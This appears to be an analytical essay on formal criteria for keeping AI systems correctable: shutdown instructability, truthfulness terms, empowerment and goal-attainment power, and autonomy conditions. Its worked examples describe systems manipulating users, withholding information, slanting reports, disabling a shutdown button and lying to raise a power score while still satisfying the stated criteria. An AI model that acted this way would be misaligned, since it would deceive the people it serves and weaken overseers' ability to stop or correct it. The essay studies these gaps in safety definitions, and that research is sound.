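Sometimes a system influences people harmfully by doing what it is supposed to do. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content he finds most interesting. A recommender with no incentive to change his beliefs would still show it to him because it is interesting. This influence would be systematic, but the path-specific objective would not account for it. Indifference is also a drawback when influence would be good, since explaining something well seems to require some concern for what the listener ends up believing.

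Human control is also hard to verify because an auditor cannot infer a system's incentives from its behaviour alone. Holtman points out that any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, such as one that awards a point for exactly that behaviour. Two systems could send the same slanted report, one to keep users from leaving and the other because of the advertisement. Both would misinform users equally, and an auditor who saw only the reports could not tell the systems apart. The auditor would need to know how each system chooses its actions, which is hard to establish for a large neural network.

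Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can produce shutdown instructability, which combines obedience, vigilance and caution. But the proof assumes that the policies that maximise the causal-indifference objective already ensure vigilance and caution. They call this a bridging assumption, and it can easily fail, as the household system that sends no report shows.

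## Requiring that the human would stop the system when needed

Indifference methods give a system no reason to inform people. Carey and Everitt address this with a definition they call shutdown instructability. It is met only if the person asks the system to stop whenever continuing would be worse for her in expectation, and the system obeys.

### The chatbot model

The definition applies to what Carey and Everitt call a shutdown problem, a causal model in which each of five variables affects the next, directly or through others:

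D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The system acts at D₁, before the request, and responds to the request at D₂. As before, H is the request and S is the shutdown. U is how well things go for the human. Separating D₂ from S allows for a system that tries to stop but fails, for instance because it has already created subagents that carry on without it.

In the chatbot version, L records whether the person values the conversation (L=1) or not (L=0), and the two are equally likely. M records whether the chatbot manipulates her. Her request matches her values if M=0 and is the opposite of them if M=1. The chatbot then chooses whether to keep running, and her utility is

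U = S × (2L − 1)

This is 1 if the chatbot runs and she values it, −1 if it runs and she does not, and 0 if it stops. The equations give the following results for four simple policies.

| What the chatbot does | Obedient? | Is she vigilant? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and follows her request | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Manipulates her and follows her request | Yes | No | −1/2 |
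| Manipulates her and does the opposite of her request | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Leaves her alone and does the opposite of her request | No | Yes | −1/2 |

A chatbot that manipulates its user and then does as she asks would meet a requirement of obedience alone, even though she would be better off if it always shut down.

### Vigilance and caution

Vigilance rules this policy out. The human is vigilant if

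E[U | pa_H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa_H] implies H = 0

Here pa_H stands for the values of everything that directly affects her request, which the definition treats as her information. The left side of the inequality is what she can expect from the system's actual policy, including how it will respond to her. The right side is what she could expect if someone made it stop. A policy ensures vigilance if this condition holds with probability 1. The definition allows the human to ask for more shutdowns than she needs, so a human who always asks the system to stop is vigilant however little she knows.

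An obedient system with a vigilant user could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the household system rearranges a user's accounts so that only it can operate them. If continuing now costs her 5 points and stopping costs her 20, she should let it continue. Caution closes this loophole by requiring that

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

where 0 is a neutral level of utility. A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

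Vigilance also distinguishes the slanted report from the plain one in the household example. Suppose that continuing is worth 1 to users who want it and −1 to those who do not. Suppose also that a user's information is her overall impression of the service, which is right 60% of the time. If her impression favours stopping, her expected value from continuing is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so she should stop. After the slanted report she continues 95% of the time anyway, so vigilance fails. After the plain report her impression is right 90% of the time and she acts on it, so vigilance holds. But vigilance also holds if the system sends nothing, because she then acts on the best impression she has.

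This result depends on how the designer draws the graph. In the original household diagram, an arrow ran directly to the user's choice from L, which is what she really wants. Under the definition, that arrow means she knows L. The plain report would then fail too, since one in ten of the users who want to stop lets the system continue.

### Why the conditions guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable policy never leaves the human below the neutral level in expectation. The proof divides the situations in which she might make her request into two groups:

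1. In some situations, stopping is better for her on the information she has. Vigilance means that she asks the system to stop, and obedience means that it does, so she gets exactly what stopping would give her.
2. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good for her as stopping, by definition.

Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution adds that E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The guarantee is only a lower bound. It compares the system with a stopped system, not with an honest or more helpful one. It is still stronger than some alternatives. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition that lets an agent resist shutdown for a while, even by improperly influencing the decision, as long as it shuts down later. The paper acknowledges that shutdown instructability avoids this weakness.

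### Changing one's mind

One way to test whether someone is really in control is to ask whether the system would still obey if she changed her mind. Carey and Everitt credit this idea to Alexander Turner, who named it non-obstruction. They formalize it by replacing the equation for U with one that represents new values, and the equation for H with one that represents how she would then behave. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] after each of them.

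A person whose values change might also pay less attention, and an obedient system cannot help someone who no longer notices when to stop it. Carey and Everitt therefore consider changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the person stays vigilant wherever she was vigilant before. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive for all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The result does not require caution because the comparison is with stopping, however bad stopping may be.

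One direction follows from the argument above. The proof of the other takes a policy that sometimes fails and constructs a utility function that makes the failure arbitrarily bad. Suppose the system gives someone 1 point in 999 situations out of 1,000, and in the remaining one she fails to stop it when she should. If she loses 1,000 points from that failure, she averages −0.001 and would have been better off stopping the system every time. This is why the definition requires vigilance with probability 1.

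Such a strict standard may make the system less useful, because a person who must never miss a necessary shutdown will probably stop the system in many doubtful cases. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they considerably reduce a model's performance. It also argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance to shutdown needs further assumptions and evidence, which makes it harder to tell whether that loss is justified.

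The non-obstruction theorem also helps to explain why human requests matter. Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown aligned if it stops whenever stopping is better for the human, whether or not she asks. The chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks, has this property because it ends up doing what she wants. In the chatbot model it does as well as the honest policy. But if she came to dislike every conversation and always asked it to stop, it would always keep running.

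Another example shows how fragile this approach is. A person has one of three equally likely preferences, and manipulation shifts her report to the next option on the list. A system that expects this shift can manipulate her, decode her report and serve her well. But if it is wrong about how manipulation affects her, its expected utility is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. A system that leaves her alone and follows her report gets 2/3 whether or not it is right about the effect of manipulation.

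### What the definition still permits

Carey and Everitt call the relation between their definition and a ban on manipulation subtle. They think the main danger from a powerful system is that it will avoid shutdown by threatening people, deceiving them or withholding information, and they claim a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot influence people in these ways. But they concede that it could influence someone's mood, her preferences or her instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it also did enough good that a vigilant person would not stop it. In their example, a system cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power.

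The same applies on a smaller scale. If the household system saves a user £300 a year and manipulates her into spending £200 on services she does not need, she is still £100 better off, so she has no reason to stop it and all three conditions hold. Carey and Everitt point out that a system could even manipulate someone into being vigilant, if its other actions made up for any harm.

Another difficulty is that the definition does not specify which values count when a person's values change. In the version of the household example where the system made 450 users dependent on it, those users were right to continue according to their new wishes but wrong according to their original ones. The non-obstruction theorem does not resolve this, because it concerns what would happen if someone's values were different, regardless of whether the system changed them.

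Because vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, the definition is also hard to apply. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises an ordinary reward subject to their three conditions, and it is sound by construction whenever some policy meets them. But a designer could run it as written only with access to that function. They acknowledge that this is unsatisfactory, since the point of a correctable system is to protect people when its designers have got such things wrong. (Instructions might still be useful to someone who had the function, because they would help if the person's values changed.)

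They suggest several approximations. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer, or designers could train the system to explain the consequences of its plans. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might detect lies. Designers could also penalise large or irreversible effects to make the system more cautious. None of these requires complete knowledge of what people value. A central question for future work, in their view, is whether any of them comes close enough to certain vigilance.

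### Withholding information from a vigilant person

A short calculation can test the claim that a system cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. Suppose that a system is harmful with probability 0.7 and useful with probability 0.3. If the human lets it run, she loses 1 point if it is harmful and gains 1 if it is useful. If she stops it, she gets 0. The system knows which case it is in and sends her one of two signals, "continue" or "stop". It sends "continue" in every useful case and in 3/7 of the harmful ones, and she knows this rule.

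The numbers are the same as the prosecutor's, so after "continue" she believes the system is useful with probability 0.5. Running it has an expected value of 0, the same as stopping it, so vigilance allows her to let it run. After "stop", she knows that it is harmful and stops it. The policy is shutdown instructable because the system obeys every request and stopping always leaves her at the neutral level.

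The table compares this rule with two others over 1,000 occasions.

| What the system reveals | Times it runs | Harmful runs | Average gain for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 300 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Continue" in all useful and 3/7 of harmful cases | 600 | 300 | 0 |

All three rules meet the definition. Compared with full disclosure, the selective signal doubles the number of runs and eliminates the human's gain. If the system avoided the tie by sending "continue" in only 40% of harmful cases, it would still run 580 times, and the human's average gain would be 0.02.

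Sometimes the system can avoid being stopped just by saying nothing. Suppose it is useful with probability 0.6 and stays silent. The expected value of letting it run is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a vigilant person lets it run every time, including the 400 occasions in 1,000 when it is harmful. If it had told her everything, she would have stopped it on those occasions and gained 0.6 on average.

Carey and Everitt's claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense. A vigilant person never lets the system continue when the information she has counts against it, but the system can influence what information she has. Vigilance still imposes the prosecutor's limit, so no signal could make her run the system in the first example more than 60% of the time. She is also never worse off in expectation than if she had stopped it.

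One could strengthen vigilance to cover all the facts, not only those she has. That would exclude the selective signal, but since nobody can foresee every harm, the only sure way to meet the condition might be to stop the system every time. A more reasonable version would cover whatever information the system has. The system would then have to tell her anything that could make stopping the better choice, and to identify those facts it would need information about how good or bad each outcome is for her. Carey and Everitt note that people who know more about a system's future behaviour can be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests, but their definition does not require the system to provide that knowledge.

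### Nayebi's truthfulness term

Nayebi instead makes truthfulness part of the system's own objective. He starts from the off-switch game, in which an assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or turn it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extended the game to cases where neither player sees everything. In that version, a rational assistant always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less-informed one. But giving the human more information can make the assistant less willing to wait, because waiting is itself a signal to her.

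Nayebi wants an assistant that waits regardless of what it or the human knows. He lets the assistant send messages in the game and gives it an objective with five terms.

| Term | How it scores the assistant |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting or switching off without her |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the expected probability that the off switch works |
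| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence it sends is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing other measures of the world, compared with doing nothing |
| Task | The ordinary reward for its work |

The weights decrease down the list, with gaps large enough that no gain in task reward can outweigh the penalty for a lie. Suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. A lie moves the truthfulness term from +4 to −4, a loss of 8 points, and the low-impact and task terms together can offset at most 5. Nayebi proves that with such weights every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working and tells no lies. If the assistant learns the terms imperfectly, his bound on the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the error.

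Nayebi relies mainly on the truthfulness term to prevent manipulation, arguing that it removes the incentive to talk someone into pressing the button for false reasons. But the term scores only the sentences the assistant sends. A slanted report gets the full +1 as long as the savings it describes are real, and so does silence. The system in the disclosure example would also get the full score if it chose a suitable test and truthfully reported the result.

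The low-impact term does not fill this gap when it measures the probability that the assistant will be off within a set number of steps, which is one of the measures suggested in the version that Nayebi published in February 2026. He writes that the term penalises any increase or decrease in the chance of a press, but the formula uses the highest probability that any behaviour of the environment, including the human, could produce. A human whom the assistant has persuaded never to press the button is still able to press it, so the measure does not change. Empowerment fails to detect persuasion for the same reason.

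Using the actual probability of a press would create a different problem. Consider again the system that is useful with probability 0.6, which a vigilant person lets run if it says nothing. A truthful warning in a harmful case would raise the probability of a press from 0 to 1, and the assistant would pay a penalty for it. Silence would cost nothing. The term would discourage selective messages, but it would also discourage warnings that the person needs. (Another suggested measure penalises changes to the assistant's own values, including changes it persuades people to make. That does address one kind of manipulation.)

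The task reward therefore mostly determines which true message the assistant sends. If that reward matches the human's interests exactly, the assistant has good reason to tell her everything, since full disclosure is worth 0.3 to her and the selective signal is worth nothing. If the reward is 1 point for every run, the selective signal earns 0.6 on average and full disclosure only 0.3. The second case is more important, since designers want a correctable system largely because they may have specified the reward badly.

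Nayebi's guarantee that the human benefits does not cover that case either. He shows that a policy can satisfy his criteria for corrigibility and still do harm on balance, so he adds vigilance and caution as assumptions and then applies Carey and Everitt's proof. Their definition requires the system's policy to ensure that the human is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes that she is. He criticises their framework for assuming access to an explicit human utility baseline, but he measures her benefit by the task reward, so his guarantee applies to her welfare only if that reward represents it correctly.

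The truthfulness term itself does not require such knowledge, because whether a sentence is true does not depend on what anyone wants. But a system required to tell the whole truth would need it. A system that manages a month of bills could report thousands of true facts, and to select the ones that might change the user's decision, it would need a model of what she values or how she decides.

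## Measuring power over all the goals a human might have

A system required to tell people everything relevant to their decisions would need to know what they value. Measuring how well a person could achieve any goal she might have, whether or not she has it now, could avoid this requirement. It would also address a problem the philosopher Isaiah Berlin discussed in his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). If freedom means that nothing stops people from getting what they want, a ruler can make them freer by conditioning them to want less. Berlin answered that freedom depends on the choices open to people, including ones they do not currently want to make.

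The household system exploited the same weakness by making users feel dependent on it. An auditor who compared the users' choices with their current wishes found nothing wrong.

### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop a measure of this kind. They define a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person would count it as achieved. The system needs a model of how someone with each goal would behave, but it does not need to know which goal she has. Her capability C to attain goal g from state s is

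- 1 if g already holds in s
- 0 if the process has ended without g
- γ × E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expectation takes into account how she would act if she pursued g, how the system acts and what other people are likely to do. C is therefore the probability that she achieves the goal, reduced for delay. If γ is 0.9, a goal that she is certain to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.81.

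Her individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over g of C(s, g)^ζ

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits, so the scale resembles that of empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a set of axioms that includes neutrality and reliability preference. Neutrality requires the score to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Reliability preference requires the score to rise if some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be greater than 1. The reason for this second axiom is that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes seems more powerful than someone who can choose only between two coin tosses.

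They suggest ζ=2, partly because it treats three extreme cases symmetrically. With two possible outcomes, the person has 1 bit of power if she decides between them, 0 if the outcome is fixed in advance, and −1 if a coin toss decides it.

### The household example

We can apply the measure to the household system by treating the two values of L as the possible goals. Given the facts, users with one goal would want to stop the system, and users with the other would want to continue. For simplicity, we leave out discounting and Heitzig and Potham's requirement that some goal already hold in the starting state. With the plain report, users with either goal get the outcome they want with probability 0.9, so their power is log₂(0.9² + 0.9²), or 0.696 bits. With the slanted report, the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, so their power is log₂(0.05² + 0.95²), or −0.144 bits.

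| What the system does | Capability to stop | Capability to continue | Power with ζ=2 (bits) | Users who get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the plain report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.696 | 90% |
| Ignores users and always continues | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Sends the slanted report | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.144 | 50% |
| Sends nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.474 | 60% |

Unlike obedience and empowerment, the measure detects the slant. It also gives the system a reason to inform people, which the indifference methods do not.

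However, the other rows are in a worrying order. The slanted report scores higher than silence although fewer users get what they want, and ignoring users scores higher still. This is because the measure gives a higher score when one goal is nearly certain to be achieved than when two goals are uncertain. Silence would score higher than the slanted report if ζ were below about 1.48. With ζ=2, leaving the decision to the user scores higher than always continuing only if she would be right more than 71% of the time. These figures cover a single decision, but Heitzig and Potham's full objective also counts power at later times, which could change the order if users who lost this decision also lost later ones.

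If the system makes users dependent before it sends the plain report, the measure stays at 0.696 bits, because it does not use the share of people who hold each goal. The system can't raise the score by making people want what it already provides, so the measure avoids Berlin's problem. But changing what people want does not lower the score either. Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could use their measure as a constraint on a system that pursues something else. If that system earned more from dependent users, the constraint would not stop it from changing their wishes.

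They also discuss a middle way, in which the system gradually learns which goals people have and gives those goals more weight. This could make it more useful, but it would bring back Berlin's problem. With equal weights, the weighted average of C² is 0.81 for the plain report and 0.45 for the slanted one. Once 95% of users want to continue, the average is still 0.81 for the plain report but rises to 0.86 for the slanted one. The system could therefore change people's wishes first and then score higher by slanting its reports.

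### The list of goals and the model of the person

The 0.696 bits depend on how the designer describes the goals. In the example, users who would want to stop the system if they knew what it did may not realize this, because they lack that information. If the designer had instead written the goal as "the system is off", the model would predict that anyone with this goal presses stop. The capability for both goals would then be 1 under every report, and the measure would always give 1 bit, just as capacity did. The model must therefore represent what people care about, what they know, and how a report affects their choices. If the model overestimated how well people see through a slanted report, the measure would score that report too highly.

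The number of goals on the list matters too. Suppose the designer distinguishes 20 ways of continuing, such as 20 levels of service, but only one way of stopping, and that users who want a particular way of continuing get it with probability 0.9 after the plain report and 0.95 after the slanted one. The slanted report then scores 4.17 bits and the plain report 4.09, so the report that keeps users from stopping now scores higher, although nothing about the users has changed.

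Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals may introduce such distortions, or even allow manipulation. One alternative they offer is counting every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes the need for a separate list of goals, but someone still has to decide which states the model distinguishes.

Neutrality causes another difficulty, which empowerment shares. An assistant that shows a person three of 50 electricity tariffs gets the same score whichever three it picks, provided that she could choose each of them equally reliably. The measure does improve on empowerment in one respect, because it allows for people's mistakes on long menus. Suppose that the chance of choosing the intended tariff from k options is

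e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β=3 and ζ=2, power is highest at about 19 tariffs, where it is 2.4 bits. It is 2.1 bits with all 50, even though empowerment keeps rising to 5.6. The assistant would have a reason to shorten the list, but no reason to keep the tariffs that suit the person best.

### What a system that maximised human power might do

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system should "softly" maximise human power, meaning that it usually but not always takes the highest-scoring action. This reduces the risk that the system will exploit errors in the measure of power. They work out the system's likely behaviour in small mathematical examples and have not yet tested it with people.

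Some of this behaviour would support human control. Suppose a person wants the system to do A or B, but gives the wrong instruction or answer 10% of the time. With γ=0.99, her capability is 0.891 if the system obeys at once. It rises to 0.964 if the system asks her to confirm and starts again when her answers conflict. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958 because of the extra delay, so the system would ask once and then obey.

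The same objective could lead the system to resist shutdown. In another example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. She has one button that pauses the system and another that destroys it permanently. With γ=0.99 for the system's own planning, it disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to press it. It leaves the pause button working only if she would press it at fewer than about 1 in 11 opportunities. A designer who wanted the system to be obedient would have to add that as a separate requirement.

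Heitzig and Potham expect that a system maximising their measure could also give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would make those people's goals harder to achieve. Suppose two neighbours each want to repair a shared drain, but neither will pay unless she expects the other to pay as well. Each doubts the other will pay, so the drain stays broken. If the system falsely tells each of them that the other has already paid, they both pay and achieve their goal, so the lie raises their measured power.

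To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and the system's own predictions. The penalty would also give the system a reason to share those predictions. It would not cover false beliefs about other matters, such as the fees in the slanted report, but those beliefs would still lower the score if they made people's goals less attainable. Heitzig and Potham are not certain that all such deception is bad, since it would occur only when it increased overall human power as they measure it.

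The measure may also miss people's dependence on the system. If people forget how to manage their bills, their predicted power may stay high as long as the system keeps working. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as though it had a small chance of breaking down or turning against people. Lost skills would then lower the score because people would need them after a failure. Accounting for people who could manage without the system but feel unable to would require a more detailed model.

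### Why influence and information do not guarantee power

Empowerment counts influence over anything, including things nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how badly this could mislead a system that maximised empowerment. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the system decides which of her controls will work.

The system can activate a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³, or 512, possible histories, and her empowerment is 9 bits. Alternatively, it can activate the controls that take her to her goals. She can go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or to none, which gives 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. A system that maximised empowerment would activate the switches, leaving her unable to achieve any of her goals.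 With 20 steps instead of three, the switches would give her 60 bits and the controls 6.3.

Goal-attainment power gives the opposite result, 2 bits with the goal controls and minus infinity with the switches, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not require any goal to hold at the start. A similar problem could arise in a household system that lets users customise every screen but not cancel a service.

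Increasing one person's empowerment may also reduce someone else's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the simulated environments. Heitzig and Potham guard against this by giving more weight to people with less power. At one setting of this weight (ξ=3), if eight people have 1 bit of power each, no gain for seven of them can make up for the eighth losing her only bit.

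A designer might instead measure how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation. In the household example, this is the mutual information between L and S. Goal revelation cannot distinguish a working interface from one that swaps the outcomes, but goal-attainment power can, because the swap in their two-goal example lowers the capability for each goal from 0.9 to 0. Reddy, Levine and Dragan made a related point in 2022 about reassigning the keys of an assistive interface.

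Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect these measures in a chain of inequalities. The earlier discussion of capacity gave the upper part of the chain, and goal-attainment power adds a lower bound, B:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information that actual behaviour generates ≤ capacity

The idea is that if people usually achieve their goals, an observer can usually tell what someone wanted from what she achieved. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and no outcome satisfies more than one. The observer then guesses wrongly with probability at most

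e = 1 − 2^I / N

A standard result called Fano's inequality converts this error rate into a minimum amount of information:

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

B is zero if e exceeds (N − 1)/N, the error rate of random guessing. The household figures below are in bits, with ζ=2.

| Report | Lower bound B | Goal revelation | Information from behaviour | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.299 | 0.531 | 1 | 1 |
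| Slanted | 0 | 0 | 0.286 | 1 |

High goal-attainment power ensures that outcomes reflect people's goals, but neither high capacity nor high revelation ensures that people achieve any of their goals. The guarantee from goal-attainment power is only as reliable as the model of human behaviour used to calculate the probabilities of success.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 simulated environments with 50 states each. They excluded both problems described above by making every outcome a possible goal and having no interface that swapped outcomes. The same state still scored highest on both capacity and revelation in only 57.8% of environments, and on both revelation and B in 41.8%. They describe this as close to a coin flip, which seems somewhat harsh, since random picks from 50 states would agree 2% of the time. On average, the state with the highest B was at the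 96th percentile for revelation. The measures may therefore often agree roughly in ordinary cases, but a system that searches for the highest score could still find states where they disagree.

### Monitoring a system in use

Capabilities are hard to measure because they concern goals that people may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower bound on revelation from two figures that a developer could estimate from records of use. One is the share of interactions in which people achieve the goal they pursue. The other is the average number of listed goals that an interaction satisfies, intended or not, which is a measure of how often success would occur by chance.

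For the household system, chance success is 50%. Actual success is 90% with the plain report, which gives a bound of 0.531 bits, and 50% with the slanted report, which gives a bound of zero. A developer would have to check the success rate as well as the bound, because a system that gave people the wrong outcome 90% of the time would also get 0.531 bits. The method requires reliable records of what each person was trying to achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this figure, since the system might learn to corrupt the measurement.

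This monitor would not detect that the system had changed people's wishes. The chain of inequalities assumes that each person's goal is fixed before the interaction and drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the system's policy. This may be a reasonable simplification for a single decision. But suppose the system spends a month making someone dependent. If the interaction begins after that month, the analysis starts with her new goal. If it covers the whole month, her goal changes partway through and the assumption fails.

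### Harms's measure and its penalty on changing values

A measure that ignores how people come to have their goals needs a separate rule against changing them. Max Harms combined the two in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), which starts from the idea that a person has power if her values affect the world through her actions. Let v and v′ be two sets of values, drawn independently from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones. Harms defines power as the difference between two averages, both scored by v:

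power = E[v(outcome) when she holds v′ but acts as someone with v would] − E[v(outcome) when she holds v′ and acts accordingly]

In his example, a queen called Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, and her servants bring whatever she orders. The average value to her is 70. If her orders instead reflected random values, each food would be equally likely and the average would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 57. If the servants ignored her orders and read her favourite food from her body language, Alice would always get pizza, but her power would be zero because her orders would make no difference.

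The fixed distribution has much the same purpose as Heitzig and Potham's list of possible goals. If Harms had used people's actual values, a system could have raised their measured power by making those values more random.

A year later, Harms reported a serious flaw in the formula and advised against using it. The formula subtracts the second average, so a system can raise its score by making that outcome bad. Suppose Alice's servants could also serve poison, which she and almost everyone else would value at −100. They could follow her orders when these contradicted her values and poison her when they matched. Suppose also that each order is for the favourite food of the values behind it. In the first average, the order is always pizza, but a third of the random values she might hold also favour pizza, so she gets poison a third of the time and pizza otherwise, which averages 20. In the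 second average, the order always matches her values, so she always gets poison. Her score is 20 − (−100), or 120, compared with about 67 for honest servants. Real people's actions usually match their values, so in practice the servants would poison her.

The rule against changing values does not depend on this formula. Harms multiplies the increase in power by a measure of similarity:

corrigibility = increase in power × similarity of values

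Both factors compare the system's policy with a policy of doing nothing. Similarity is 1 if people's values have the same distribution under both policies and 0 if the distributions do not overlap. Harms does not specify the exact measure, but a simple choice is the overlap between the two distributions. In the household example, half of users would have wanted to continue if the system had done nothing, but 95% want to after it makes them dependent. The overlap is 0.5 + 0.05, or 0.55, so the system loses 45% of its score.

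This is the first measure in this section that responds to the change in wishes. But it multiplies the two factors, so a system could still score higher by manipulating people if doing so doubled the increase in their power, since 2 × 0.55 is more than 1. The system would also lose the same 45% if those users had changed their minds because the service saved them time and money. Harms admits that his rule discourages a system from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by discussing the history of philosophy, and says he does not know a better one.

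*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that he understates the problem, because even plain, true information can change what someone wants. A later note concedes that this may be an overstatement. For example, if a user would stop wanting a service if she learned what it costs, the system could keep its similarity score higher by not telling her. The rule also discourages a system from protecting someone against manipulation by others that would otherwise have succeeded.

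## Requiring that the choice be the person's own

Harms's rule penalises every change in a person's values, even one she would welcome. To penalise only the objectionable changes, a designer needs an authenticity condition, which is a test of whether a choice or desire is the person's own. Philosophers of autonomy and free will have proposed several. Many of them were asking when people are morally responsible for their actions, which is a slightly different question from who controls an AI system. But for decades they have studied the case that is difficult for input-based definitions, where a person does exactly what she wants but someone else arranged for her to want it.

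### Endorsing one's own desires

Under Harry Frankfurt's condition, a person's will is free when the desire she acts on is the one she wants to act on. A desire to do something is a first-order desire, and a desire about first-order desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes, is a second-order desire. A Pomona College course page quotes Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing he could resist the craving. The addict can sensibly complain that "a force other than his own" makes him take it.

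To turn this into a predicate, a world model would need one variable for the desire the person acts on and another for the desire she wants to act on, and the predicate would require them to match. This test would catch some of what the household system did. Suppose 200 of the 450 users it made dependent wish they felt less anxious about money. The test flags them because they let the system continue but wish they didn't want to. The test passes the other 250, who have come to think it sensible to leave money to an expert. Training the system to pass the test would give it an incentive to persuade the first 200 of the same view.

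Robert Kane uses B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* to object to Frankfurt's account, as McKenna (2014) recounts in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*. In the novel, the founder of a community has conditioned its residents since childhood to want only what they can have. They are thoroughly satisfied with themselves, and their first-order desires always agree with their second-order ones. They are therefore as free as anyone can be on Frankfurt's account, but Kane thinks their purposes really belong to the people who conditioned them.

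Frankfurt accepts this kind of result. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), quote his view that how freely someone acts does not depend on the origin of the conditions that lead to the choice. A designer of a control predicate can hardly agree, because the society in *Walden Two* would then satisfy the predicate.

Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), which defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them. He also required procedural independence, meaning that the reflection must not result from influences that subvert a person's critical faculties. This excludes manufactured endorsement. But as Dworkin recognised, someone then has to distinguish the influences that subvert those faculties from the ones that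 improve them. A designer would have hoped that the condition would supply that distinction.

### A history the person would accept

John Christman moved the test from the desire itself to how it developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he counts a person as autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of anything that inhibits it.

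This condition can separate two groups of users that the earlier measures treated alike. The 450 who changed their minds because the service saved them money would presumably accept how they came to like it. Many of the 450 whom the system made anxious would be angry to learn which messages had made them so. The designer does not have to list the acceptable influences, because each person's reaction to how she came to her choice determines which influences were acceptable.

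The world model would need a record of how the desire formed, a prediction of how the person would react to that record, and a test for anything that inhibits her reflection. The result would depend mostly on the prediction, since few people ever see such a record.

A system could steer the reflection by writing the record. The household system keeps the logs, and it could describe a month of worrying messages as financial education without stating anything false. A system could also change the standards by which people judge the record. If influenced Bob learned how he became a conspiracy theorist, he might thank the system for showing him the truth. His reflection need not be inhibited or irrational, because he may reason as well as before but start from different values. Natural Bob would reject the history, but giving the earlier self a veto has the same drawbacks as the initial-reward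 objective.

### Values that bypass a person's judgement

Alfred Mele's cases show why history seems to matter even when two people have the same psychology. De Marco and Cyr (2024) discuss two of them in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he had mixed feelings about his cruelty, and he freely worked to get rid of them. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values overnight and implants Chuck's. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour, finds on reflection that it fits her new values, and kills him.

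Sally and Chuck both endorse what they do, but many people judge that only Chuck is responsible. According to Mele, this is because Sally's new values bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and sustain values, while Chuck used his.

A world model could represent this with a variable E for the person's evaluation of an influence. The influence M can then change her values V by two routes, M → E → V and M → V, and the condition forbids changes by the direct one. Let m be the actual influence and m̄ a default, such as silence. Bypassing occurs if

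V(m, E(m̄)) ≠ V(m̄, E(m̄))

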